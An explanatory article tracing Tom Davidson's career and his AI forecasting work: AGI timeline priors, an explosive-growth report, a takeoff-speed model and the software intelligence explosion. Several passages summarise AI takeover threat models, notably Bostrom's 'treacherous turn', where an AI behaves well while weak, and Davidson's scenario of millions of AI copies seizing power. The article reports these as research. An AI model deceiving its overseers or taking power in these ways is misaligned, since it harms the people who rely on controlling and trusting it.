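# Tom Davidson's career: from science teacher to modeller of AI takeoff

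## How did Tom Davidson get from teaching science to forecasting AI?

Tom Davidson is a researcher who forecasts when very capable AI might arrive and how fast the world would change once it did. He is a senior research fellow at Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. He became known at Open Philanthropy, a large US grantmaker (now Coefficient Giving), for a 2023 model of how quickly AI might go from partial to full automation of human mental work. He previously worked at a London school and at a start-up.

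Three terms run through everything he has written. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do practically all the mental work people do, though definitions vary in the details. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, meant programs that can perform virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more money than a human would cost. In his 2023 report he meant AI that could readily perform about 100% of cognitive tasks as well as a human professional. AI timelines are forecasts of when AI will reach a given level, such as AGI. Takeoff speed is how quickly AI passes from large economic impact to full automation, and Davidson measures it in years, from AI that could automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could automate 100%. Two forecasters can agree that AGI will arrive in 2040 and still disagree completely about takeoff, if one expects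 twenty years of gradual automation beforehand and the other expects one. (On his website Davidson now also uses the phrase for a later stretch, from broadly human-level AI to superintelligence.)

### From Oxford to Open Philanthropy

Davidson took a master's degree in physics and philosophy at Oxford. He then taught science at a comprehensive, a non-selective state school, in East London through Teach First, a scheme that places graduates in schools. After that he worked as a data scientist at BridgeU, an education technology start-up. He joined the grantmaker Open Philanthropy in January 2020, according to its staff biography, which gives no dates for the other steps. His first assignment there was to assess arguments that transformative AI might come relatively soon, which affected how much money should go to reducing the risks of AI and how much to other causes.

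His biographies have grown shorter since then. Forethought's current one, *Tom Davidson*, lists his degree, Open Philanthropy, the UK government's AI Security Institute and a spell as "a data scientist at a startup". Neither it nor his own website mentions his teaching. Someone who read only those pages would think he went from Oxford into technical work.

### Leaving the classroom

Davidson gave the fullest public account of his career change in a May 2023 podcast interview with 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice to people who want to do good with their work. Near the end of the three-hour interview, the host, Luisa Rodriguez, asked whether the arguments about AI risk had ever seemed far-fetched to him. He said they had, and described several phases in his attitude to them.

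Davidson's move towards AI began with *Superintelligence*, the 2014 book in which the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that an AI far cleverer than people could escape their control, with catastrophic results. Davidson found the argument fairly plausible but was not sure what to do about it. He was also listening to the 80,000 Hours podcast and reading around the subject. Eventually he found the case for AI risk, and for longtermism (the view that protecting the long-run future is a central moral priority), plausible enough to justify changing careers.

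He left partway through the school year, when teachers do not normally leave. He told Rodriguez that he felt he was abandoning his pupils and still felt bad about it. He called it a tough decision with real downsides, but he does not "unambiguously regret it", because he got to where he was "a fair bit earlier" than he otherwise would have.

The whole passage, including the part about his beliefs, lasts under three minutes. Rodriguez said that he had decided to leave teaching and try to work on AI full time, and he agreed. Neither of them mentioned BridgeU at that point, though Rodriguez had listed his data science job there in her introduction nearly three hours earlier. The exchange therefore makes it sound as if he went straight from the classroom into AI research, when he had a technical job in between. Davidson did not explain how he got that job, whether he took it as a deliberate step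 towards AI, or how long he stayed. The passage does show why he left teaching, and that he thinks some of the burden fell on other people.

### Doubts about the arguments

Davidson had changed career partly because of *Superintelligence*, but he then lost some of his confidence in the book. He told Rodriguez that in 2020 he read counterarguments by Ben Garfinkel and Tom Adamczewski, concluded that the original case was weaker than he had realised, and felt "a little bit disillusioned". Both critics had worked at the Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford centre that Bostrom directed.

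The Garfinkel piece was probably the long interview that Howie Lempel, Robert Wiblin and Keiran Harris published in July 2020 as *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*. In it, Garfinkel questioned the "brain in a box" picture, in which a single system goes quickly from unremarkable to far beyond human ability while the rest of the world has nothing comparable. If progress is smoother than that, people should meet weaker versions of any dangerous behaviour first and have a chance to correct them. He also doubted a step in the argument about goals. A very intelligent system could in principle pursue almost any goal, and most goals would go badly for people if pursued single-mindedly, but this is little guide to which goals engineers will actually produce, because the same training shapes both a system's abilities and its goals.

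Adamczewski's essay, *A shift in arguments for AI risk* (2019), is older than Davidson's recollection suggests. It traced how much of Bostrom's case rests on a sudden jump in capability. The jump lets one system gain a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead so large that nobody can check it. It is also why developers could not solve the problem by trial and error, and why Bostrom expected a "treacherous turn", in which a system behaves well while it is weak and stops once it is strong. Without the jump, all three claims lose much of their support. Other writers, including Paul Christiano and Katja Grace, had argued that even without a jump, badly aligned AI might spread gradually through the economy until human values no longer shaped events. Adamczewski complained that the newer arguments were generally less detailed than the old ones, and that it was often unclear which of them motivated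 the people working on AI.

The two critics had shown that a great deal depended on how fast and how unevenly AI would improve, and that nobody had worked this out very carefully. They had not shown that AI was safe, but they had identified a question that Davidson would later spend years on.

If his doubts did set in during 2020, Open Philanthropy was by then already employing him to assess arguments of just this kind, which makes the episode odder than he made it sound. He was also already testing objections in public. In February 2020, a month after he started there, Alexis Carlier published *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?*, written with Davidson. Economists have long studied the principal-agent problem, in which one party (the principal, such as an employer) must get another (the agent) to act in its interest. The economist Robin Hanson had argued that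 this literature gives little support to the fear that clever AI agents would bring disaster on the people they serve. Carlier and Davidson concluded that the findings do not transfer easily to AI, either as support for that fear or as evidence against it. Economists' models rarely include agents more intelligent than their principals, and the results change a good deal when the assumptions do.

By 2023 Davidson had settled on what he called a somewhat adjusted version of Bostrom's argument. In this version, the evidence about whether an AI system shares its makers' aims is likely to be ambiguous, competition pushes developers to go ahead anyway, and people fail to deal with the problem in time. The argument does not depend on a single machine making an overnight leap in ability. Davidson did not think catastrophe was certain or alignment impossible.

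### Odds on AGI from very little evidence

Davidson seems to have learned his trade by writing two major reports, both published in 2021. Senior colleagues set the questions and supervised. Nick Beckstead prompted the report on timelines and guided it throughout; Holden Karnofsky prompted the one on economic growth, and Ajeya Cotra, who had written Open Philanthropy's main forecast of AI timelines, gave extensive guidance. Outside academics reviewed both reports. The two critics who had shaken his confidence also helped with the timelines report. Garfinkel reviewed an earlier draft in depth, and Adamczewski checked the calculations and built an interactive tool that let readers enter their own assumptions.

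That report came out in March 2021. In it, Davidson imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956, the year usually given for the founding of AI as a field, and who heard each year only how much effort had gone into AI and that AGI had not yet arrived. He asked what probability that person should give in 2021 to AGI arriving by the end of 2036.

He started from a rule that the French mathematician Laplace used to estimate the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow, given only that it has risen on each of the last N days. Laplace treated each day as a trial with a fixed but unknown chance of success, and assumed that all values of that chance were equally likely at the outset. This gives a probability of (N + 1)/(N + 2), as if you had already seen one extra day with a sunrise and one without. If each of the 64 years from 1956 to 2020 is counted as a failed trial for AI, the same rule gives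 a 1 in 66 chance of AGI in the next year and about 20% over the next sixteen.

Davidson thought this was much too generous. Laplace's rule gives the first trial a 50% chance of success, so someone applying it in 1956 would have put the probability of AGI at 50% within a year and 91% within ten years. The result also depends on the length of a trial, which is arbitrary. If a trial lasts a month instead of a year, the ten-year figure rises to 99%.

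His remedy was to treat Laplace's rule as one member of a family, with four settings to choose:

- the first-trial probability, or how likely success looked at the very start;
- the number of "virtual successes", which controls how fast failures pull the estimate down;
- the date at which to start counting;
- what counts as a trial.

With one virtual success the arithmetic is simple. If the first-trial probability is 1/N, then after n failures the chance of success on the next trial is 1/(N + n). Take Davidson's central value of 1/300. After 64 failed years the chance for the next year is 1/364. The chance of failing in all of the following sixteen years is 363/364 × 364/365 × … × 378/379, in which nearly everything cancels to leave 363/379. The chance of at least one success is therefore

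16/(299 + 64 + 16) = 16/379, or about 4.2%.

This matches the 4% in the report. Laplace's starting point of 1/2 gives 16/(1 + 64 + 16) = 16/81, so changing the first setting alone cuts the answer from about 20% to 4%. That setting also has the weakest support. Davidson got his range of 1/1000 to 1/100 by comparing AGI with other things, such as ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is openly trying to build. He listed eleven examples of such technologies, with a median completion time of 75 years. He called all his arguments for the range fairly weak and said a reasonable person could differ from his numbers by a factor of three or more.

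Calendar years are also not the only way to count effort. He tried counting growth in the total work done by AI researchers, and growth in the compute (the amount of calculation) used to develop the largest systems. Both were rising fast, so many more "trials" would fit between 2020 and 2036, and the odds went up:

| What counts as a trial | Low first-trial probability | Central | High | High, counting from 2000 |
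|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| Researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| Compute | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

He combined the approaches to get a single figure. He gave 30% of the initial weight to each way of counting and 10% to the possibility that AGI can never be built, and said he had chosen these weights by intuition. He then adjusted them according to how well each had predicted the failures so far. The resulting probability of AGI was about 8% by 2036, with a plausible range of 1% to 18%, and about 20% by 2100, with a range of 5% to 35%.

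The exercise's most lasting point may be that decades of failure to build AGI only slightly lower the estimated chance of success. In the worked example, sixty-four years without AGI lowered the yearly chance from 1/300 to 1/364. The field's record of failure alone therefore can't justify putting the probability of AGI by 2036 well below 5%. A forecaster would also need to have expected, before research began, that AGI would take hundreds or thousands of years.

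Still, the 8% was only a starting point, to combine with other evidence. The method leaves out how capable AI systems are and how quickly they are improving, which Davidson acknowledged some people consider the most important evidence. Epoch AI, a research group whose board he now sits on, explains the method's assumptions in an illustrated guide, *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022). By the 2023 interview, Davidson was taking the omitted evidence into account and found it hard to see how AGI would fail to arrive by 2040.

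### Could AI make the economy grow ten times faster?

The growth report followed in June 2021 and began as a check on the timelines work. Cotra had estimated a roughly 50% chance of transformative AI by 2050 and 80% by 2100, where "transformative" meant that world output would grow by some 20–30% a year. Those estimates had to be wrong if economics gave strong grounds for expecting growth to stay near 3% for the rest of the century. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021) examined whether it did, setting the threshold for "explosive" growth at 30% a year. Davidson explained in a plain-language companion piece, *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth* (2021), that the world economy doubles every 20 to 30 years at 3% growth and every two or three years at 30%.

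The historical record supports conflicting forecasts of economic growth. Income per person in the richest economies has grown steadily at roughly 2% a year for about 150 years, but over a longer span growth has sped up. In the data Davidson used, growth in world output first passed 0.03% a year around 5000 BCE, 0.3% around 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900. The first tenfold rise took more than six thousand years and the second about five hundred. Extending that pattern gives 30% growth a year within decades. Davidson's colleague David Roodman had fitted a curve to the long record that, taken literally, reaches infinite output by 2047.

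Davidson needed a reason for the acceleration to decide how seriously to take such curves, and he found one in theories that explain growth through new ideas. Without new ideas, twice as many workers with twice as many tools would produce roughly twice as much. But more people also have more ideas, and everyone can use a good idea at once, so output more than doubles. For most of history, extra output meant that more people survived, and more people meant more ideas, which raised output again, so growth kept getting faster. Then, around 1880, families in the richer countries began to have fewer children as they grew wealthier. Extra output no longer led to more people, and growth stopped accelerating.

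AI could restore this feedback loop. If AI systems can replace human workers, including researchers, extra output can pay for more AI systems, which produce more ideas, which raise output further. An economy can build computers much faster than it can raise children. Davidson also found that many models designed to explain the steady growth of the twentieth century predict explosive growth once machines can substitute very well for labour, so the case for explosive growth does not rest only on rough estimates of output in the ancient world.

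The most direct objection to this mechanism is that automation may never be complete, and that the few tasks which still need people will hold everything else back. Suppose that every product takes ten hours of work, and machines learn to do nine of them at almost no cost. Output per worker can then rise only about tenfold, however good the machines get at those nine hours. An economy growing at 30% a year would still take almost nine years to grow tenfold, so if the automation came quickly, a bottleneck of that size might end explosive growth early without preventing it. If people still had to do a larger share of the work, or if adoption were slow, growth might never reach 30%. The argument therefore depends on how much work machines remain unable to do, which growth theory cannot establish.

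Davidson also considered the objection that new ideas seem to be getting harder to find, since the number of researchers has grown exponentially for about eighty years while growth in income per person has only held steady. Another objection came from the most comprehensive expert survey he could find, in which every respondent thought it 90% likely that growth in income per person would average below 5% a year until 2100. He gave the survey some weight but pointed out that its organisers had shown the experts only twentieth-century growth rates and had not raised the possibility of advanced AI.

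He had sent the draft to economists, some of them sceptical, and published their reviews and his exchanges with them. Benjamin Jones, in *Comments on “Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?”*, found the report thought-provoking and praised its balance. Davidson found some of the objections partly convincing. He concluded that explosive growth by 2100 is "plausible but far from certain". He also thought it highly plausible that growth would instead fade towards stagnation, which could happen if population growth slows and AI does not make up for the missing researchers.

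## How does his 2023 model estimate the speed of AI takeoff?

In his growth report, Davidson had examined what AI could do to the economy if it replaced human workers, but not how suddenly it would replace them. He took up that question next in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023). He circulated a draft in early 2023, and Open Philanthropy put the report on its website in June. In it, he estimated takeoff speed, the number of years between 20% and full automation of cognitive tasks. His median estimate was about three years.

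The estimate covers tasks that AI could "readily" automate, meaning that organisations could profitably automate them within a year if they made it a priority. It therefore concerns what AI could do rather than how widely people use it. Davidson weighted each task by its economic value in 2020. He called the 20% starting point fairly arbitrary, but a few one-off successes, such as automated driving, might be enough to reach 5%, and by 50% AI might already have transformed the world. At 20%, AI could add roughly $10 trillion a year to a world economy of about $100 trillion.

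### What he took from Bio Anchors

Davidson built on Cotra's 2020 timelines forecast, usually called Bio Anchors. Cotra had estimated how much compute it would take to train AGI, partly by comparison with the human brain, and then projected when developers could afford it. Davidson used her approach to estimate the training requirement, and his median was 10³⁶ FLOP with 2020 algorithms (a FLOP is a single calculation, such as adding two numbers). That is about a trillion times what the largest language models with published figures had needed.

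Davidson made two major changes to Cotra's model, which he explained in a post about the draft. Cotra had assumed that algorithms and chips would keep improving at steady rates, but he made their progress depend on research spending, which he expected to rise as AGI came closer. He also included the work that AI systems would do before AGI, especially in AI research and chip design.

Both forecasts assume that 2020 algorithms would have been good enough for AGI, given enough compute and a few years to adapt them. Better algorithms then simply reduce the amount of compute needed. This lets Davidson measure all progress with a single quantity:

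effective compute = software × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent

"Software" here means the efficiency of the training algorithms, "FLOP per dollar" depends on the quality and price of the chips, and "spending" is the money spent on the largest single training run. If developers use twice as much compute and their algorithms become twice as efficient, effective compute grows fourfold.

### How big is the gap?

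The effective FLOP gap is how many times more effective compute it takes to train AGI than to train AI that can perform 20% of cognitive tasks. Davidson's best guess was four orders of magnitude, or 10,000 times, and he thought anything from one to eight orders of magnitude was plausible. The gap influenced his results more than any other input except the total training requirement.

His evidence for the size of the gap was thin, and it gave very different estimates. OpenAI's GPT-3 took about 300 times more compute to train than GPT-2. Davidson guessed that two more improvements of that size might cross the gap, which would take 300 × 300 = 90,000 times more compute, or about five OOMs. Brain sizes suggested a much smaller gap. People with brains 10% bigger score about five IQ points higher on average. If that trend held up to a brain ten times bigger (Davidson called this extrapolating "heroically"),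 the difference would be around 120 points. That seemed easily enough to cross the gap, and training an AI model ten times bigger might take only 10 to 100 times more compute.

The brain comparison is flawed because it treats intelligence as a single scale. AI is far better at some tasks than others, so it might automate 20% of them long before it could manage the rest. The gap would exceed five OOMs if the early tasks required training only on examples lasting seconds and the remaining ones required training on projects lasting months. Four OOMs is a compromise between these arguments, and nobody had measured the gap.

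### From eight years to three

To work out how quickly the world would cross the gap, Davidson needed a rule for turning research spending into progress. He took it from semi-endogenous growth theory, in which progress comes from research but each advance is harder to find than the last. In its simplest form:

growth rate of technology = r × growth rate of total research spending to date

He estimated from past data that r was about 5 for chips and 1.25 for software. Doubling all the money ever spent on software research would make algorithms about 2.4 times as efficient. But each doubling costs twice as much as the one before, so progress slows if the annual budget stays flat. Davidson expected total software spending to grow by about 25% a year once investors had "woken up" to the potential of AI. Algorithmic efficiency would then grow by 1.25 × 25%, or about 31% a year, and double every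 2.2 years.

He expected better software, better chips and higher spending to increase effective compute by a total of about 0.7 orders of magnitude (OOMs) a year at first. Part of this growth could come from developers using a larger share of the world's AI chips for one training run. Once they could no longer increase that share, growth would fall to about 0.4 OOMs a year. At the average rate of about 0.5 OOMs a year, an increase of four OOMs would take about eight years.

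The Full Takeoff Model, Davidson's simulation of the wider economy, includes complications that this sum leaves out, such as the delay between designing better chips and producing them, and the effort wasted when too many researchers work on the same problems at once. When the simulation assumed no help from AI, crossing the gap took about 12 years.

Automation then brings the figure down to about five. At each step, the simulation calculates the effective compute in the largest training run and converts it into a share of tasks that AI can perform. AI then does that share of the work in research and in the economy. This raises effective compute, so AI can do more tasks at the next step. Investment also speeds up once AI can readily automate 6% of tasks.

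How much partial automation helps depends on the tasks that still need people. Davidson represented this with a CES model, short for "constant elasticity of substitution", which sets how far more work on one task can make up for too little on another. If AI automates a share x of the tasks, output rises by a factor between

1/(1 − x) and 1/(1 − x)³

Automating half the tasks multiplies output by two to eight, and automating 20% multiplies it by about 1.25 to 1.95. The lower figure in each range applies if AI only matches human output on its own tasks while people move to the others. The upper figure, which is the lower one cubed, applies if there is unlimited AI labour for the automated tasks. The power of three reflects Davidson's guess about how much the remaining tasks limit output, and a worse bottleneck would mean a smaller power.

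He also assumed that some tasks need equipment, which neither people nor AI can replace. His "wild guess" was that unlimited AGI without any extra equipment would raise world output only about sixfold but speed up chip research about a hundredfold. In a reply to questions about the report, Davidson explained the difference by imagining billions of copies of the cleverest people, running at a hundred times normal speed. They could greatly accelerate research, but they would do much less to increase the supply of goods and services at a fixed level of technology.

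The last reduction, from five years to three, came from treating the inputs as uncertain. In a Monte Carlo analysis, Davidson and Epoch AI ran the simulation 10,000 times with inputs drawn at random from ranges he had chosen. They redrew any combination of inputs that implied AI could already automate more than 1% of the economy or 5% of AI research. When AGI is fairly easy to train, a large gap would put the 20% mark at or below what existing systems could do, so this check removed many of the large gaps. The median gap fell from 4 to 3.3 OOMs, which cut takeoff to about four years. The random draws also allowed for AI research being easier to automate than other work, which shortened takeoff by roughly another year.

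### The forecasts of 2023

Davidson adjusted the simulation's results to form his own estimate. He gave more weight to a takeoff of under a year because he thought there was some chance of a sudden jump in AI's abilities, which the model rules out. He also thought that practical delays would make takeoff slower in most other cases. These adjustments hardly moved the median but made the range much wider. All the figures assume that AGI arrives by 2100 and that nobody makes an unusual effort to slow down.

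| Percentile | Monte Carlo (years) | Monte Carlo if AGI is easier to train (years) | Davidson's own view (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10th | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 20th | 1.2 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| 50th | 2.9 | 1.7 | 3 |
| 80th | 7.6 | 3.9 | 10 |
| 90th | 12.5 | 6.1 | 20 |

The middle column uses a median training requirement of about 10³¹ FLOP instead of 10³⁶. Takeoff is faster when AGI is easier to train, partly because there is less room for a large gap and partly because developers can still make quick gains by spending more.

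The main analysis put the median date for full automation of cognitive tasks at 2043, ten years earlier than Bio Anchors' 2053 under the same assumptions about training requirements. Most of the difference came from AI speeding up its own development, and some came from larger training budgets. Another run of the simulation, which Epoch AI published with a mathematical *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, gave 2045 and a median takeoff of 3.6 years.

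Garfinkel and Adamczewski had pointed out that much of Bostrom's case depended on a sudden jump. Davidson's simulation contains no such jump and still produces a takeoff of a few years, so smooth progress does not guarantee much time to correct mistakes. The blog Astral Codex Ten compared this to Mount Everest, whose face is continuous but which you still wouldn't want to ski down. Davidson also expected the step from AGI to superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at practically everything, to take less than a year unless people chose to slow down.

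In May, before the report appeared in June, he told 80,000 Hours that one of its main inputs, 10³⁶ FLOP, was too high, largely because GPT-4 had impressed him. He said a lower figure would make takeoff even faster. He also put his median for the gap at about 3,000 times, compared with 10,000 in the report.

In the same interview he said that the effective compute used to train leading models had been growing tenfold a year. He later corrected this in a note on the transcript, saying that tenfold was the rate for AI as a whole over the previous decade and that large language models had been growing by more like sixfold. This changes the rough sums in the interview, since growing 3,000-fold takes about three and a half years at tenfold a year and about four and a half at sixfold, without any speed-up from AI.

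Davidson also put the probability that AI would take control from humanity by 2070 at close to 20%. A year earlier, after spending a morning on the question, he had put it at a little over 10%. AGI now seemed more likely and closer, which left less time to prepare. In the scenario that worried him most, AI first makes AI researchers perhaps five times as productive and soon afterwards does all their work. A laboratory could then run roughly 100 million copies of the AI, and if their goals conflicted with people's, he did not think it would be very hard for them to take power. The 20% is his personal judgement, not a result of the simulation, which does not model AI systems' goals.

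### What the model leaves out

Davidson listed many of the model's weaknesses himself. He left out data, which developers also need and can't necessarily increase as fast as compute. He assumed that people put new AI to work immediately. He also assumed that progress would come from improving existing methods, so anyone who thinks AGI needs a fundamentally new approach has little reason to accept his dates. He told 80,000 Hours that the view that AGI needs such an approach was "looking worse and worse with each passing year".

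Davidson also conceded weaknesses in the model's economics when readers pressed him. The model moves workers to new tasks the moment AI takes over their old ones, which he agreed was unrealistic for industries like trucking. He thought this mattered less in AI research, where AI would probably take over parts of jobs and leave researchers to do the rest. He called the treatment of investment a significant weakness, because he had assumed that spending would rise and had not modelled whether it would be profitable. If AI companies failed to capture enough of the value they created, they might be unable to raise money for much larger training runs, and takeoff would be slower.

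A critic who examined the code found a less obvious problem. Raising the estimate of the compute needed for full automation makes early automation easier in the model, which it should not, even if the estimate for 20% automation stays the same. This happens because the code calculates the requirement for 5% automation by extrapolating downwards from the gap between 20% and 100%. With Davidson's best guesses, 20% automation takes 10³² FLOP and 5% takes about 10³⁰·⁶. Raising the requirement for full automation a thousandfold, to 10³⁹, lowers the figure for 5% to 10²⁹·⁵, about a twelfth of what it was. The model's investor "wake-up" then happens roughly two and a half years earlier.

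Davidson commented on the critique before it appeared. If tasks vary widely in difficulty above the 20% mark, they may well do so below it too, so the shape of the curve is a reasonable guess. But people who used the model could easily miss that they were making this guess.

The same critic questioned one of Davidson's main conclusions, that for a given difficulty of AGI, a slower takeoff means AGI arrives sooner. Davidson's reasoning was that useful AI appears earlier and has longer to speed up research. In the simulation, making takeoff two years shorter delays AGI by about three years. The critic replied that this holds only if you can change one input without changing the others, whereas in reality, whatever slows takeoff may also delay AGI. For example, if firms find it hard to fit AI into their work, AI will probably do less to speed up research as well. The objection seems right to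 me, but it limits when Davidson's conclusion applies and doesn't refute the mechanism behind it.

Another reviewer gave Davidson five reasons to expect longer timelines. AI-generated text and copyright lawsuits might reduce the supply of good training data. Models might be unable to reason abstractly, however much compute they had. Automation might add less to economic growth than Davidson assumed. A Chinese invasion of Taiwan could cut off the most advanced chips, which the reviewer thought would cause a delay of about 20 months. The reviewer also argued that large research efforts waste more work than the model allows for, and a larger penalty for this moved the estimated date of full automation from 2040 to 2045.

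Davidson thought the review made many good points. Another commenter replied that doubling each researcher's speed with an AI assistant is different from doubling the number of researchers, who would get in each other's way. The commenter also found that the harsher penalty added only two or three years under other settings. The doubts about reasoning look weaker now, because by early 2026 AI systems were completing tasks that take people hours, largely thanks to the kind of scaling and better algorithms that Davidson had modelled.

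### Rerunning the model with later data

The forecast dates turned out to be too late because algorithms improved faster than the model assumed. In 2025 John Crox put newer figures into the model, and Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reviewed the results in 2026. Cotra and Davidson were fairly close on spending and chip prices, but they had expected algorithms to become about 30% more efficient each year, and the actual figure was about 200%. Cotra had relied mainly on one study of image recognition and lowered its estimate because she suspected that progress towards AGI would be slower. Davidson adopted her cautious figure, though he noted in the report that a faster rate would bring AGI forward by two to five years.

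Crox estimated that total effective compute was growing about twelvefold a year, compared with about 2.5-fold in the original settings. That change alone moved the model's predicted date for full automation from 2040 to late 2034. He then estimated that the AI systems of late 2024 could automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks, which implied that AGI would need far less compute than Davidson had assumed. With both changes, the model predicted full automation in late 2028. The average across Crox's cautious, central and aggressive scenarios was about 2030.

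The corrected growth figures account for only about half of the shift to 2030, though Astral Codex Ten attributes the date to them. The rest depends on the 2.5% figure, which Crox admitted was hard to support with evidence. In Crox's central scenario, AI goes from automating 20% of AI research to automating all of it in about two years, compared with Davidson's original median of 4.3 years for research tasks. In Davidson's original model, too, if AGI is easier to build, it comes sooner and takeoff is faster.

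## What has he worked on since, and how have his views changed?

After the takeoff report, Davidson worked as a research scientist at the UK government's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced AI systems for dangerous abilities, and then joined Forethought. His biographies do not give dates for either move, but he probably made both between mid-2023, when he was still at Open Philanthropy, and March 2025, the date of the oldest article Forethought lists under his name.

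He published eight articles that month, some with co-authors, and nearly all were about AI speeding up AI research. His 2023 model had covered the whole economy, but he now focused on whether AI progress would keep accelerating or peter out if AI did all AI research and the supply of chips stayed the same. Better software needs no new factories, so AI could improve fastest this way, leaving people the least time to prepare.

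### Can AI improve itself on the same chips?

*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) makes two claims. The first is that soon after AI can do all of AI R&D, a company could run vastly more automated researchers than there are leading human ones, which would make progress much faster than it is today. The second is that progress would probably keep accelerating, because the automated researchers would build better AI, which would do better research. Eth and Davidson call this continued acceleration a software intelligence explosion, which could produce dramatically more advanced AI within months, even with fixed computing power.

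Diminishing returns have the opposite effect. Which effect is stronger depends on r, the measure of research returns from his 2023 model. It is the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research effort to date doubles.

Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Each time software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many automated researchers, so research goes twice as fast. But the next doubling also takes more work, by a factor of 2^(1/r). If r is 2, it takes about 1.4 times as much work, so at double the speed it takes about 71% as long as the previous doubling. If r is 0.5, it takes four times as much work and twice as long. If r is 1, it takes twice as much work and the same amount of time.

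If the first doubling takes six months, the next four take:

| r | 2nd doubling (months) | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12 | 24 | 48 | 96 |
| 1 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 1.2 | 5.3 | 4.8 | 4.2 | 3.8 |
| 2 | 4.2 | 3.0 | 2.1 | 1.5 |

Eth and Davidson estimated r by comparing how fast AI software had improved with how fast the number of human researchers had grown. They found that software had probably improved faster, which puts r above 1. Davidson's later central estimate was 1.2, almost the same as the 1.25 he had used in 2023.

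The evidence for it is weak. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. A lot of the probability lies above 1, but the ranges also extend below it, and the measures of research effort and progress are both very imperfect. An error of a few tenths is enough to change the prediction from acceleration to slowdown.

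Even if r is above 1, the explosion may be modest. At 1.2, ten doublings (a thousandfold improvement) would take a little over three years in the example above. The outcome also depends on how fast progress is at the start and how much room for improvement is left.

Davidson and Tom Houlden put ranges on all three quantities in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (August 2025). They assumed that full automation would at first make software progress between 2 and 32 times as fast as in recent years, with a median of 8. They gave r a range of 0.4 to 3.6, and assumed that software could become 6 to 16 orders of magnitude more efficient before reaching its limits. They concluded that a software intelligence explosion would probably (about 60%) fit more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and they put the chance of it fitting in more than ten years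 of progress at about 20%. Both estimates are conditional on AI having already automated AI research, so they are not forecasts of what will happen by a given date.

### What could hold it back

Davidson has since spent much of his time studying why the feedback loop might fail. The most serious reason is that researchers need compute to test their ideas, so a million extra researchers might achieve little if they all have to share the same chips.

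The CES model from his 2023 report can express this objection. If labour and compute are equally important, the pace of research is

pace = (½ × labour^ρ + ½ × compute^ρ)^(1/ρ)

where a more negative ρ means that labour is a worse substitute for compute. Hold compute at 1 and let labour grow without limit. With ρ at −1, the pace can never more than double. With ρ at −0.4, it levels off at about 5.7 times the original, and as ρ approaches zero the ceiling disappears. Economists have estimated ρ for workers and machines in ordinary industries, and many of their figures imply a low ceiling.

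Davidson replied in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (April 2025) that those estimates come from fairly small changes in the ratio of workers to machines, so they are a poor guide to what happens when labour grows a millionfold. Automated researchers might also become smarter as well as more numerous, and so choose better experiments. As Eth and Davidson had pointed out, better algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs, so a fixed stock of chips can run more experiments over time.

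That last reply works only if small experiments are informative. Davidson discussed this difficulty with James Tillman, a research fellow at Forethought, in Forethought's 2026 podcast episode *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre*. Some of the most important advances in AI have been "scale-dependent", meaning they help only in large systems. Tillman and Davidson's examples include the transformer, the design behind modern language models, and mixture of experts, in which only part of a model runs for each piece of text. Automated researchers limited to small experiments might test such an idea, see no benefit and discard it. Davidson accepts that this could make progress much slower if the scale of training stopped growing.

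Tillman also doubts one estimate of how far software could improve. It extrapolates from the "Chinchilla" scaling laws, which describe how a language model's performance depends on its size and the amount of training data. Taken to the extreme, the estimate implies that an ideal brain would be the size of a honeybee's and would learn for a million years. If the real limit is much closer than this estimate suggests, a software intelligence explosion could start but reach that limit early.

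Another obstacle is that developers train each new generation of AI from scratch, which can take months. Davidson examined this in *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (March 2025). Developers can use some of their efficiency gains to shorten training. For example, if algorithms become four times as efficient, a three-month training run could take six weeks and still use twice as much effective compute as before. Davidson found that retraining would not stop progress from accelerating, but the acceleration would typically take about 20% longer. The delay matters more if progress would otherwise have been extremely fast, because that leaves less time for each run.

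His 2023 model left out data, which he returned to in September 2026 with *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion (but they will slow it down)*. The worry is that automated researchers can produce unlimited code and text but not unlimited experience of the outside world, so AI might excel in the laboratory and disappoint elsewhere. Davidson thinks this would slow the process but, like retraining, wouldn't stop it. This objection is harder to settle than retraining because the answer depends on how efficiently future systems learn from data, which automated researchers would be trying to improve.

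### The evidence from inside Anthropic

Most of these arguments relied on data about human researchers, but in November 2026 there was some evidence about AI itself. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, had sent a small team to spend eleven weeks at Anthropic, the company that develops Claude. The team interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on models, training compute and staffing.

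METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks 1.9 times as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). It based the estimate on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and the estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026).

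METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current speed-up, though other factors had probably contributed in late 2025. People were still essential because AI could not yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of model training.

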